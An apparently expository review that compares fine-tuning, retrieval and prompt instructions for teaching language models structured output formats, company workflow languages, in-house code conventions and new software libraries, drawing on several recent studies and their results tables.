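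This looks different from the forgetting in the previous section, where a model gave the wrong country for a town. Gemma may still have stored the facts but no longer responded to questions by answering them. Losing the facts would also produce a score of zero, so the score can't show which happened. Including some ordinary questions in the training data might have prevented the problem, but Bohnet and colleagues used standard settings and deliberately left out safeguards such as early stopping so they could observe forgetting as it developed.

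LoRA preserved accuracy on Natural Questions with 64 training examples, but with 512, accuracy fell below 20%. The best labelling result took 8,192 examples and came with substantially more forgetting. At least with these settings, LoRA mostly delays forgetting rather than preventing it.

The results depend heavily on the training settings. For full fine-tuning, the learning rate ranged from 0.0001 to 0.001, which is high for updating every weight. At the lowest rate, Gemma avoided severe forgetting but didn't learn to label words. At 0.0005, it learned poorly and still forgot a lot. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that some rate may avoid both problems, but they did not find one, and they showed single training runs instead of averages.

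The experiments also provide no evidence about new facts, although Bohnet and colleagues conclude in the abstract that in-context learning is effective for "incorporating factual knowledge". On Natural Questions, the prompt contained other questions with their answers, not documents that could help answer the question being asked. The gains were small and not statistically significant, and Bohnet and colleagues attribute them to the model picking up the expected answer format. They cite earlier work for the weakness of fine-tuning on facts and don't test it themselves. Their results are useful for comparing two ways of supplying examples, but they aren't evidence about search, because the examples in the prompts did not come from a search program.

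### Output formats and constrained decoding

A program that reads a model's output needs it in a fixed format, often JSON, which stores information in named fields. A schema lists the fields and the values each one may take. The billing company might want `{"customer": 17, "amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"}`, with no other text and a currency from an approved list.

The company could fine-tune a model on examples of this format or describe the format in the prompt. It could also use constrained decoding, software that permits only valid output. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) describes the method as a mask over the possible next tokens. At each step, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid JSON object, removes the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities:

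p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), where the sum runs over the permitted tokens u

Suppose a customer pays in euros, and at the currency field the model gives "€" a probability of 0.6, "USD" 0.2, "EUR" 0.15 and "GBP" 0.05, where each option is one token. The schema doesn't permit "€", so the software removes it and divides the other probabilities by 0.4. "USD" now has a probability of 0.5 and "EUR" 0.375, so the most likely output is a valid code for the wrong currency.

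Ahn, Son and Yu (2026), in *STAGE*, measured the difference between valid and correct output when Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, extracts information from reports. Each prompt contained a report and a schema, which the model had to fill in with 95 values on average. To build the dataset, they had language models write a report around a real spreadsheet table and propose a schema and values, then checked that every value appeared in the table. They trained the model on 18,560 examples and tested it on 851 others.

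The original model already followed the schema 91.2% of the time but put the right value in the right place for only 68.8% of the fields. The table shows how these scores changed.

| Change to Qwen3-4B | Output that follows the schema (points) | Correct values (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | +3.1 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the STAGE dataset | +7.1 | +21.9 |
| Fine-tuning on JSONSchemaBench | −6.8 | −9.2 |
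| Fine-tuning on ScrapeGraphAI | −16.2 | −19.8 |
| Fine-tuning on Glaive function calls | −47.9 | −34.5 |

Fine-tuning on the right data was far better than constrained decoding. The share of outputs that were correct in every field rose from 38.0% to 74.3%. Smaller models started lower and gained more. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for example, followed the schema 21.6% of the time before training and 93.4% after.

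The last three rows suggest that training on a format that only resembles the desired one can be worse than no training. Those datasets also teach models to produce structured output, yet training on examples of software function calls, for instance, roughly halved the share of valid answers.

Part of the gain in correct values may come from learning how this dataset arranges its information, since the training and test examples came from the same process. Ahn and colleagues also tested the models on real documents, including political advertising invoices. The original model followed the schema on 84.8% of invoices between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens long, and the trained model followed it on all of them. The trained model's advantage in following schemas generally grew with document length on other public records too. Its advantage in correct values carried over less clearly to real documents,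 and a stronger base model became somewhat worse at individual invoice lines after training.

Ahn and colleagues didn't test worked examples in the prompt. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied how much improving the instructions can help. They asked models to solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and return the reasoning and the answer as two JSON fields. A response counted only if the answer was correct and the JSON was valid.

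| Correct and valid answers (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short handwritten prompt | 44.4 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Constrained decoding | 52.5 | 15.3 | 32.8 | Not tested |
| Optimised prompt | 84.2 | 87.4 | 85.8 | 95.2 |

GPT-4o solved 95.7% of the math problems but scored zero because it put code block markers around its JSON, which the checking program rejected. Gemma also added the markers and scored zero. A few lines of code could remove them, so the zeros reflect the strictness of the test more than a missing skill.

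The optimised prompts came from AloLab, a program in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a model's failures and rewrites its instructions over several rounds. Galeone and colleagues developed AloLab at their own company, Alomana, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their result still shows that these models could produce the format without training, given the right wording. Finding that wording was not trivial. When the weaker Claude 3 Haiku rewrote the instructions for Llama, the average score was 61.0% and varied widely from run to run.

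The comparison is unfair to constrained decoding because the prompts in that condition did not describe the format that the software enforced. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that the method should not make a model worse when the prompt asks for the enforced format, because the software then blocks only answers that would have been invalid anyway. In the paper's tests, constrained decoding consistently beat free output when the prompt asked for the format, though reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning in ordinary text.

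That argument seems mostly right but too simple. Ahn and colleagues gave the model the schema, and constrained decoding still slightly lowered the share of correct values. This may be because forcing a token early in an answer changes what the model writes afterwards. *Constrained Decoding* cites Reddy and colleagues (2026) for a similar explanation.

Complicated schemas cause further trouble. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all rely on constrained decoding. Each service supported only some schema features, and accuracy sometimes fell even when the output was valid. None produced valid output for company filings with a 369-field schema.

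For simpler cases, the method is an easy precaution. *Lot Machine* (2026), on extracting data from auction catalogues, reports small gains for most models. The models that ran on local hardware, with their weights compressed to save memory, produced no valid JSON from instructions alone, so they needed the method. Estimates of how much it slows responses vary widely. Ahn and colleagues measured about 9% more waiting time, while Galeone and colleagues measured 3.6 to 8.2 times as much. Different software may explain some of this gap, and so may the missing format instructions, which could have led to long or repetitive output.

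A company that needs valid JSON from a capable model should try clear instructions and constrained decoding before it considers fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is more useful when the model is small, when documents are long, or when it is hard to decide what belongs in each field.

### A company's workflow language

Many companies have their own programming languages, which rarely or never appear in a model's training data. In *A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation*, Bassamzadeh and Methani (2024) studied one from Microsoft that customers use to automate office tasks, such as posting a message to colleagues whenever someone creates a new form. Each program, or workflow, is a short sequence of function calls, sometimes with conditions. The study covered about 700 functions.

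The researchers started from workflows that users had built and had GPT-4 write a matching request for each. They used the resulting 67,000 pairs to fine-tune Codex, an older OpenAI model for code, with LoRA. For retrieval, they gave GPT-4 the 20 pairs whose requests were most similar to the new request, along with function definitions, which describe what each function does and list its parameters. The test had 1,000 requests.

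Bassamzadeh and Methani scored a workflow by the functions it called and their order. They took the longest sequence of calls that appeared in the same order in the model's workflow and the reference workflow, then divided its length by the length of the longer workflow. In one example, the model made both correct calls but added an unnecessary one to fetch the user's profile, so it scored 2/3. By this measure, fine-tuning and retrieval scored almost the same.

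The types of error differed more. Bassamzadeh and Methani published only differences from the fine-tuned model, not the error rates themselves.

| Added to GPT-4's prompt, besides 20 examples | Syntax errors (points) | Invented function names (points) | Invented parameter names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the functions in the examples | −5.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| Definitions that resemble the request | −1.4 | +1.2 | +6.8 |
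| Both | −2.7 | +0.9 | +2.0 |

GPT-4 with retrieval made fewer syntax errors than the fine-tuned model but invented more function and parameter names. This is the reverse of what we would expect from the rule of thumb that fine-tuning is better for form, such as syntax, and retrieval is better for facts, such as these names.

A plausible explanation is that 20 examples can show most of the grammar, which all workflows share, but not all 700 functions. If the search misses the function that a request needs, GPT-4 has to guess its name, whereas the fine-tuned model was trained on many uses of most functions. Another test in the paper supports this explanation. Raising the number of examples from 5 to 20 reduced the rate of invented function names by 7.3 points and of invented parameter names by 15.2, but of syntax errors by only 3.4.

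However, the two methods used different models, and GPT-4 was generally the stronger one, so its fewer syntax errors may be due to the model and not the retrieved examples. The fine-tuned model's advantage on names is more impressive because it was the weaker model, but the name figures cover only workflows that passed the syntax check.

Bassamzadeh and Methani favour retrieval partly because the functions keep changing, and a search index can include new ones without retraining. This argument is reasonable, but they left testing on unseen functions to future work. Their test requests came from the same process as the training data, which gives the fine-tuned model an advantage on function names it already knows.

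### Completing lines of in-house code

Code completion is a purer test of conventions, because the model has to write the next line as the company's programmers would. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, compared the methods on the code behind WeChat, Tencent's messaging service. They fine-tuned models on 120,000 C++ files and used the same files as the collection for retrieval. Each test gave a model 20 lines from another file and had it predict the next one. The strictest measure counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real line exactly.

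The researchers tested six open code models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models by continuing pretraining on the files. For retrieval, they split the files into functions and classes and put five of these snippets in the prompt.

| Method | Lines predicted exactly, average of six models (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 24.8 |
| Random snippets | 24.2 |
| Definitions of the functions that the code calls | 27.0 |
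| Fine-tuning | 44.2 |
| Five similar snippets, best embedding model | 49.2 |
| Five similar snippets, BM25 keyword search | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning and BM25 together | 57.4 |

Retrieval with BM25 keyword search beat fine-tuning for every model. *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion* (2025), which also studied WeChat's code, likewise found that keyword search did consistently well. Search by meaning worked better with more capable models. In-house code is full of unusual names, which keyword search can match exactly. The choice of search method mattered, since snippets retrieved with one embedding model helped no more than random ones.

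Definitions of the relevant functions helped very little, whereas similar code more than doubled accuracy. In one case, the original model tried to load a configuration with a plausible but wrong call, `Read(conf)`. It correctly used `SetFileIfUnset` when given retrieved code from a different part of the system that handled its configuration similarly. A definition explains what a function does, but an example also shows when the company's programmers use it. For conventions of this kind, retrieval seems to work best when it finds examples rather than documentation.

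The test may favor retrieval somewhat. Wang and colleagues removed duplicate files, but large codebases contain many functions that programmers copied and adapted, and a search can find the original. They also don't report splitting the files by date, so the collection may have included code written after the test lines. Copied functions and later code also help fine-tuning, but less directly. Exact match is a narrow measure too, because a different line could do the same job, and nobody ran the code to check.

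Fine-tuning also damaged the models' general programming ability. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, average pass@1 fell from 44.7% to 34.0%. Scores for translating between programming languages hardly changed. The results for a second set of programming tasks are unreliable because the largest Qwen model's scores after training are identical to the smallest's, which looks like a copying error in the paper.

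The learning rate in this experiment was 0.000005, which is 20 to 200 times lower than the rates Bohnet and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. So a low rate seems to prevent total collapse but not all forgetting, at least when the model trains on about 400 million tokens of one company's code.

### Writing functions for new frameworks

*KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write whole functions that work, which is much harder than predicting a line. (This is a different team from the one that trained Llama-2 on articles about films.) The team collected 11 recent software frameworks, which are large libraries that also determine how a program is organised. For some frameworks, the model had to write 131 core functions from real projects, averaging 52 lines each. For the others, it answered multiple-choice questions.

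The main comparison used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, whose training data ended before the frameworks appeared. The researchers trained it on the frameworks' documentation, source code and examples by continued pretraining, which the paper calls supervised fine-tuning. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash described each function in this material, and Qwen learned to write the function from its description.

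| Method | Functions that pass every test (%) | Average share of tests passed (%) | Knowledge questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 15.5 | 19.6 |
| Continued pretraining, all weights | 6.5 | 13.4 | 29.7 |
| Continued pretraining, LoRA | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on descriptions and code | 8.9 | 19.4 | Not tested |
| Retrieval, keywords | 7.4 | 18.9 | 30.3 |
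| Retrieval, embeddings | 8.8 | 18.9 | Not tested |

No method helped much with writing code. The differences in the first column are too small to rank the methods, because each figure averages four fields of software, some with few functions. In one field, continued pretraining lowered the score from 22.2% to 16.7%, which matches a single function out of 18 and is enough to account for the whole drop in the average.

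Supervised fine-tuning produced the clearest gain, but only in one field, frameworks for building AI agents. There it raised the average share of tests passed from 17.1% to 35.2%, while continued pretraining left that share about the same. As with facts, training on material that resembles the test worked better than training on the raw documents.

Fine-tuning and retrieval each improved the answers to knowledge questions by about ten points. These questions covered different frameworks from the coding tasks, so the model may have learned more about some frameworks than others, rather than learning the facts but not the skill.

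About a third of the original model's errors involved nonexistent functions or wrong arguments. Many others broke a framework's rules about data. In one case, the model combined two kinds of score as if they were alike, although the framework assigned one to each token and the other to the whole answer. That distinction is an implicit convention in the framework, so a search built from the function's name and parameters, as in this experiment, could easily miss it.

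Coding agents did much better when they used a strong model. An agent can search files repeatedly, run its code and correct mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, solved 6.1% of the tasks on its own and 34.2% inside Anthropic's agent, Claude Code. On the frameworks for retrieval systems, where every other approach in the main comparison scored zero, Claude Code solved 62.5%. The necessary information was therefore available, but five search results were not enough to convey it. Part of the gain must come from testing and correcting the code, which the other methods couldn't do. Claude Code used about 620,000 tokens per task, compared with 1,760 for the model alone. Two open-source agents built on the weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did slightly worse than that model by itself.

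### What decides the outcome

None of these studies varied only the kind of material, so any general account is an interpretation. Four properties of the material seem to matter more than whether it counts as a fact or a skill.

The amount of material affects the two methods differently because training has to fit all of it into the weights, while retrieval has to find only what each request needs. When Wang and colleagues enlarged their collection from 90,000 to 120,000 files, retrieval with BM25 gained another 2.3 points on the three smallest Qwen models, and fine-tuning gained about 0.4. Jiang and colleagues found that continued pretraining worked less well for frameworks with more material, while the amount made no clear difference to retrieval. Retrieval's advantage is limited if searches often miss what a request needs. With the workflow language, a model trained on all 700 functions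 will then invent fewer function names.

Short instructions usually belong in the prompt. "Return only the JSON, without code-block markers" is one sentence, and conveying it doesn't require thousands of training examples. But a model may need training to do a task well even when the rules are short. The rules of Blocksworld fit in a few lines, and Gemma still planned much better after training. The tone experiment described earlier shows that short instructions can also be easy to train into a model, so for tone or a simple format, the choice may depend more on cost than on accuracy.

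Training is more attractive for something that applies to every output, because it is done once, while a longer prompt adds processing to each request. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training took about 15 hours on average on a server with eight GPUs. Retrieving five snippets lengthened the average prompt from about 250 tokens to 2,500 and cut the processing speed to 22%, so an hour of work took about 4.6 hours. As a rough estimate, if the same server did both jobs, training would have saved more time than it took once the fine-tuned model had done about four hours of work. This estimate ignores accuracy, which was almost ten points lower with fine-tuning. The argument hardly applies to a one-line instruction, which adds very little to a prompt.

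A rule that applies only sometimes is riskier to train. The billing company might want JSON when another program asks for an invoice but ordinary sentences when a customer does. A model trained only on requests from programs could start answering customers in JSON, much as Gemma labelled the words in questions instead of answering them. The training data would need examples of both kinds of request.

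Material that changes often is better kept in the prompt or the search index, but a task may have both a stable part and a changing part. Ahn and colleagues trained their model on thousands of different schemas and still placed the current schema in the prompt. The model therefore had to learn only how to fill in schemas in general, and a new field would not require retraining. The billing company could likewise train a model to follow whatever style guide is in the prompt, instead of training it on the current guide.

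## Which method works better for unfamiliar software libraries?

The better method depends mostly on how many new functions a task needs and whether worked examples are available. If a task needs one new function, putting its documentation in the prompt works far better than training on it. If it needs about five to seven, small models do better after training on thousands of worked examples than with a bare description of each function in the prompt.

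### One new function per task

Liu and colleagues built *NovelAPIBench* from functions that Python libraries such as pandas and SciPy added or changed after December 2023. The 1,670 tasks for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cover 856 functions from 20 libraries. Each task describes what the program should do without naming the function, so the function must come from the model's training or its prompt.

To see which information matters, Liu and colleagues split the documentation into four parts: the signature (the function's name and a description of each argument), up to three usage examples, a prose explanation of how the function works, and its source code. They then put different combinations of these parts in the prompt by hand.

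| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Prose explanation | 3.2 |
| Name only | 20.4 |
| Signature | 43.0 |
| Source code | 50.0 |
| Usage examples | 67.2 |
| Signature and usage examples | 69.5 |
| Everything | 71.4 |

The prose explanation probably did so badly because it often leaves out the function's name. Only 14% of the programs written from the explanation called the right function. Supplying the name cut the share of tasks in which the model chose the wrong function from 83.1% to 41.9%. Adding the arguments reduced parameter errors from 19.4% to 6.6%. A usage example such as `issue_invoice(17, 40, currency="EUR")` supplies both the name and the arguments in a form the model can copy. Examples beat signatures by 18 to 25 points in all six models Liu and colleagues tested.

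Signatures matter more when a library changes an existing function than when it adds a new one. For changed functions, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 58.8% of the tasks with signatures, 61.2% with examples and 71.4% with both. For new functions, the figures were 39.6%, 68.5% and 69.1%, so adding signatures to examples made almost no difference. One changed function, from the image-generation library diffusers, had gained an optional argument that sets the type of its output. An example that omits such an argument doesn't show that it exists. The billing library's `currency` argument is required, so every valid example would include it.

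These results somewhat overstate how much the examples help, because Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write the tasks using the same examples, so the examples resemble the solutions. When the team generated new examples and repeated the test on 1,617 tasks, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 61.0% with examples alone and from 70.9% to 65.5% with everything. The new examples still worked much better than signatures overall, but they were 8 points worse on changed functions.

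The scoring also checks only the calls to the new function, not the program's final output. Some programs that pass may therefore give wrong results, and some valid alternatives may fail.

### What search loses

For the retrieval test, Liu and colleagues split the documentation into overlapping 512-word passages and put the five that best matched the task into the prompt. This search, which the first section used to illustrate the accuracy formula, found the right function for 77.4% of the tasks and lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 51.0%.

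Compared with oracle context, using search lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 65.3% on tasks where it found the right function, and from 60.1% to 1.9% on tasks where it missed it. The misses, 22.6% of tasks, account for about 13 points of the overall loss (0.226 × (60.1 − 1.9)). The other 7 points or so came from the 77.4% of tasks where search found the function (0.774 × (74.7 − 65.3)).

That second loss could come from missing parts of the function's documentation or from distracting passages about other functions. Liu and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

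The search could probably be better. The embedding model reads only the first 512 tokens of a passage, so any text after that had no effect on whether search found the passage. In the full documentation, 81% of passages were longer than this limit. Examples again did better than signatures, with 44.8% of tasks solved compared with 25.6%, partly because search found the right function more often from its examples.

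### Training on other functions

Liu and colleagues then tested whether training on some functions helps a model use others. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with LoRA on 1,502 tasks covering 722 functions and tested it on 348 tasks covering 178 other functions. Supervised fine-tuning used prompts without documentation, while most prompts in retrieval-aware training included documentation for the right function mixed with documentation for two others. The team also tried three knowledge-editing methods, which aim to insert specific facts into a model.

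| Training | Solved without documentation (%) | Solved with full documentation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 71.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.3 | 82.8 |
| Retrieval-aware training | 1.7 | 85.3 |
| GRACE (knowledge editing) | 0.3 | 70.1 |
| MEMIT (knowledge editing) | 1.7 | 72.1 |
| AlphaEdit-LoRA (knowledge editing) | 1.1 | 75.6 |

The first column is unsurprising, since a model can hardly guess the name of a function it has never seen. In the second column, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy with documentation by 11.5 points, even though the model had trained without documentation in its prompts. The model must have learned a skill that carries over to new functions, rather than a fact. None of the editing methods produced a statistically significant gain.

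Fine-tuning partly taught the model to use the function it was given. In 24 of the 348 tasks, the untrained model ignored the documented function and wrote its own version. Each fine-tuned model did so once. In one task, the program had to take login details out of a request. The untrained model removed each field by hand, while the fine-tuned one called the library's `get_and_pop_keys` and handled the error it raises when a field is missing. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning solved 40 more tasks than the untrained model, so using the provided function could account for about half of the gain. Some of the untrained model's own versions may have worked and failed only because the benchmark requires the new function.

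The rest of the gain came from better code around the call. The untrained model failed 37 tasks because of errors in this code. Supervised fine-tuning solved 16 of these, and retrieval-aware training solved 24. But the two trained models also failed 17 and 20 tasks that the untrained model had solved. Liu and colleagues trained each model only once, so the difference between the two methods may be partly due to chance.

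Larger models use documentation better without fine-tuning. On 1,476 tasks shared by all three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, the 7-billion-weight model solved 71.6% with full documentation, the 14-billion-weight model solved 85.0%, and the 32-billion-weight model solved 85.4%. The larger two also rarely replaced the documented function with their own code. Without fine-tuning, the 14-billion-weight model did about as well as the 7-billion-weight model did after retrieval-aware training, although the two scores come from different sets of tasks. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune the larger models, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning would have helped them much.

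### Training on the functions themselves

A company with a new library would normally train on that library's own functions. To test this case, Liu and colleagues used functions that each had an easy, a medium and a hard task. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, rotating which one was held out, which gave 780 test tasks.

With the same training settings as before, the model solved 1.9% of these tasks without documentation. Training it for more than three times as many passes at five times the learning rate raised this to 19.5%. By then the model solved 97.4% of its training tasks, so it had learned those solutions but often couldn't use the same function in a new program. Without fine-tuning but with full documentation, the model solved 65.6%, compared with 71.4% on the main set, probably because fewer of these 780 tasks are easy.

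With documentation in the prompt, the model performed about equally well whether or not it had trained on the target functions. It solved 74.6% of the tasks after training on those functions and 73.1% after training on others from the same libraries, a difference within the margin of error. Practice with a particular function mostly gave the model information that the documentation already supplied.

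Two training tasks per function is very little training, though. In the experiments on facts, models could recall a fact reliably only after training on many versions of it, and the same may be true of functions.

### Tasks that combine several functions

In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested training on a much larger scale. They wanted tasks that resemble work with a company's private library, so they chose two recent public libraries that the models barely knew. ndonnx builds machine-learning models from array operations, and numba-cuda runs Python code on graphics processors. The researchers asked three small models for the exact signatures of each library's functions, and no model got more than 7.3% right for either library.

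Programmers wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda, with about nine tests each to check the program's output. A solution needs 4.56 functions on average for ndonnx and 6.73 for numba-cuda.

Documentation helped much less here than in *NovelAPIBench*. Zhang and colleagues included the signature and a description of every required function in the prompt, but no examples. On numba-cuda, pass@1 rose only from 8.13% to 13.10% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 29.95% to 39.04% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. In one failed ndonnx program, the model multiplied an array without first converting it to the library's own type, although the prompt included that requirement. In another, it called a function with one argument instead of three.

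Seeing a library's documentation can help a model use it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 23.4% to 52.6% on ndonnx with the same kind of documentation that Zhang and colleagues used. Their conclusion that seeing the documentation doesn't enable a model to use the library is therefore too strong as a general claim.

### How PriCoder writes its own training data

Few programs use a library that is new or private, so there is little to train on. Zhang and colleagues' method, PriCoder, has the model write the programs itself. It first picks one to five functions and gives the model their descriptions, and the model writes a task and a solution. Each function's chance of selection depends on the weight

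w = 1 / (c + 1)^0.7

where c is the number of accepted programs that already use it. A function that appears in nine programs has a weight of 0.2, so it is a fifth as likely to come up as one that appears in none. This spreads the training data over the whole library.

The model then receives two or three of its earlier tasks and combines them into a new one. For the billing library, it might combine issuing an invoice and listing late payments into a task that bills every late customer. Two-thirds of the final training data comes from this second stage.

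A model that doesn't know a library will write many faulty programs for it. PriCoder therefore discards solutions that aren't valid Python, runs the rest against tests the model wrote, and then has a model judge whether each task is realistic and its solution appropriate. For ndonnx, only 15% to 44% of the valid programs passed the tests, depending on the model. Running the code provides information the model lacks, because a call to an invented function crashes.

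Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to train each model on programs it had written itself, 20,000 for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda. The way PriCoder produces these programs strongly affects the results. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 48.0% of the ndonnx tasks after PriCoder, compared with 33.0% after training on the same number of programs that it had written directly from the complete documentation, with no combining or filtering. For numba-cuda, the figures were 35.6% and 17.9%. The whole process for ndonnx took 16 to 28 hours on a server with eight GPUs, including less than 45 minutes of training.

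### PriCoder compared with retrieval

Zhang and colleagues compared the trained models with several ways of supplying material in the prompt.

| pass@1 (%) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ndonnx | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, numba-cuda | Llama 3.1 8B, ndonnx | Llama 3.1 8B, numba-cuda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.4 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Ten retrieved descriptions | 28.4 | 16.7 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Four retrieved examples | 41.9 | 31.0 | 22.1 | 17.2 |
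| Descriptions of all required functions | 52.6 | 25.0 | 30.4 | 13.1 |
| PriCoder, nothing in the prompt | 48.0 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 23.6 |
| PriCoder, descriptions of all required functions | 56.4 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 27.8 |

PriCoder beat ordinary retrieval of descriptions by a wide margin. It even beat oracle context with descriptions in three of these four cases, and in both cases for a third model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The trained models did better still when they were also given the descriptions.

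The retrieved descriptions helped so little because search rarely found the right ones. It returned 23% of the functions that an ndonnx task needs and 4% of those that a numba-cuda task needs. Two more elaborate methods, which first split the task into steps, found at most 19% for ndonnx and 10% for numba-cuda. If search finds each function 23% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all the functions for a task that needs four only 0.3% of the time. That row of the table therefore reflects the difficulty of search more than the value of documentation.

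The retrieved examples give a fairer comparison because they came from the same collection of programs that PriCoder used for training. Training on all the programs scored 5 to 10 points higher than putting the four most similar ones in the prompt. On numba-cuda, those four examples helped more than descriptions of every required function, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding about examples. Zhang and colleagues didn't try examples and complete descriptions together, so they may not have compared PriCoder with the strongest possible prompt.

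Documentation was also slightly better at teaching models which functions exist, while training was better at teaching them when to use each one. On ndonnx, averaged over the three small models, 26.3% of the original models' calls to the library were to functions that don't exist. Descriptions in the prompt reduced this to 1.6%, and training with PriCoder reduced it to 4.3%. This comparison slightly favours documentation, because the models given descriptions were also told that the listed functions were the only ones the task required. The original models used 21.1% of the functions a task required, compared with 46.9% for models given descriptions and 62.2% for models trained with PriCoder.

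PriCoder's gains did not carry over to another library. After training on numba-cuda programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 23.6% of the ndonnx tasks, about the same as before training. After training on ndonnx programs, it did slightly worse on numba-cuda than before training. The gains therefore can't come mainly from practice with the task format. Liu and colleagues likewise found almost no benefit for functions absent from training when the prompt contained no documentation. They did see a benefit when the prompt included documentation, but Zhang and colleagues did not test transfer under that condition.

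Training on the library's source code made the models much worse. After Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to write each function's code from its description, its score on numba-cuda fell from 16.0% to 2.4%. Writing a function and calling it are different tasks, so a company that has only its library's source code would need to turn it into usage examples before training.

PriCoder lowered pass@1 by at most 6.4 points on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short, general programming tasks, and most drops were much smaller. Retrieval often did more harm. With numba-cuda descriptions in its prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost 26 to 32 points on HumanEval because it tried to use the library in programs that didn't need it. But the researchers ran the search for every request. A system that searches only when a task involves the library would avoid most of this harm.

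### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In *NovelAPIBench*, documentation raised accuracy from almost zero to 71.4%, and training on the functions worked much less well. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, documentation often helped only modestly, and training usually worked better. Four differences between the studies explain much of this contrast.

First, the documentation differed in content. Zhang and colleagues supplied signatures and short descriptions. The closest equivalent in *NovelAPIBench*, signatures with prose explanations, gave a success rate of 46.9%. Examples accounted for most of the increase from there to 71.4%.

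The number of new functions matters too. Liu and colleagues built each task around one new function, while Zhang and colleagues' tasks need several. One wrong call usually makes a program fail. If a model uses each function correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right 44% of the time in a task that needs five, and all seven right 32% of the time in a task that needs seven. The model also has to work out how the functions fit together, which a separate description of each doesn't explain.

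Liu and colleagues also filtered their tasks in two ways that increase the effect of documentation. They first removed tasks that the tested model could solve without documentation, which keeps the starting score near zero. They then removed tasks that GPT-5 mini could not solve with documentation, which raises the tested model's score with documentation. The second filter accounts for nearly all of the 475 tasks dropped after the first. If Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had failed every one of those, its score with full documentation would have been about 56% instead of 71.4%. Zhang and colleagues kept any task that a programmer could solve.

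Finally, the amount of training data differed greatly. Liu and colleagues trained on two tasks per function. PriCoder's training data for ndonnx used each function about 400 times on average, since it had 20,000 programs that each used an average of 3.7 of the library's 179 functions. The weak result from training in *NovelAPIBench* may therefore be due mainly to too few examples.

If one function in the billing library is renamed, its new signature and an example belong in the prompt. Training makes more sense for a large private library whose functions programmers constantly combine, especially if the company has to run a small model on its own computers. But each new version of the library could make some of the example programs used for training wrong, and Zhang and colleagues did not test how well a trained model performs after the library changes.

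### An earlier experiment with invented updates

*CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) had already shown the advantage of examples in tests of small changes to functions that models already knew. (A different team wrote *NovelAPIBench*.) GPT-4 invented 161 changes to 54 Python functions, such as a `reverse` argument for NumPy's sorting function `argsort`, and wrote 670 tasks that call for them. A solution counted only if it passed the tests with the new version of the function and failed with the old one, which shows that it used the change.

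| Tasks solved using the change, pass@1 (%) | CodeLlama 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | DeepSeek-Coder 7B v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Description of the change in the prompt | 6.7 | 10.3 | 11.8 |
| Continued pretraining on the description | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples | 22.9 | 27.7 | 29.4 |

Continued pretraining on the description of the change did not help, although putting the same text in the prompt did. Supervised fine-tuning on two worked examples of the change, mixed with two of an unrelated change, worked best for all three models. Liu, Pandit and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models examples but the prompted models only a description, so the comparison is uneven, as in the PriCoder study.

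The larger commercial models of the time made much better use of the description, which raised GPT-4's score from 2.7% to 34.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.9% to 58.7%. Both final scores were higher than any trained small model's. Neither commercial model was fine-tuned.

Training also had serious side effects. On a sample of HumanEval tasks, CodeLlama's score fell from 39.8% to 17.0% and the newer DeepSeek-Coder's fell from 67.1% to 37.3%, though the older DeepSeek-Coder improved slightly. The newer DeepSeek-Coder learned to use the new feature more often, but the share of the benchmark's own tasks it solved, with or without that feature, fell from 46.8% to 38.7%. The learning rate, 0.001, was ten times the one Zhang and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference in side effects.

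### Old knowledge against new documentation

A changed function poses a problem that a new one doesn't, because the model may remember the old version. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models follow documentation that contradicts what they learned in training. They collected 270 real updates to eight Python libraries, covering 45 functions that the libraries had withdrawn or planned to withdraw, 128 changed functions and 97 new ones. They asked 11 models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, to write a short program showing how to use each function.

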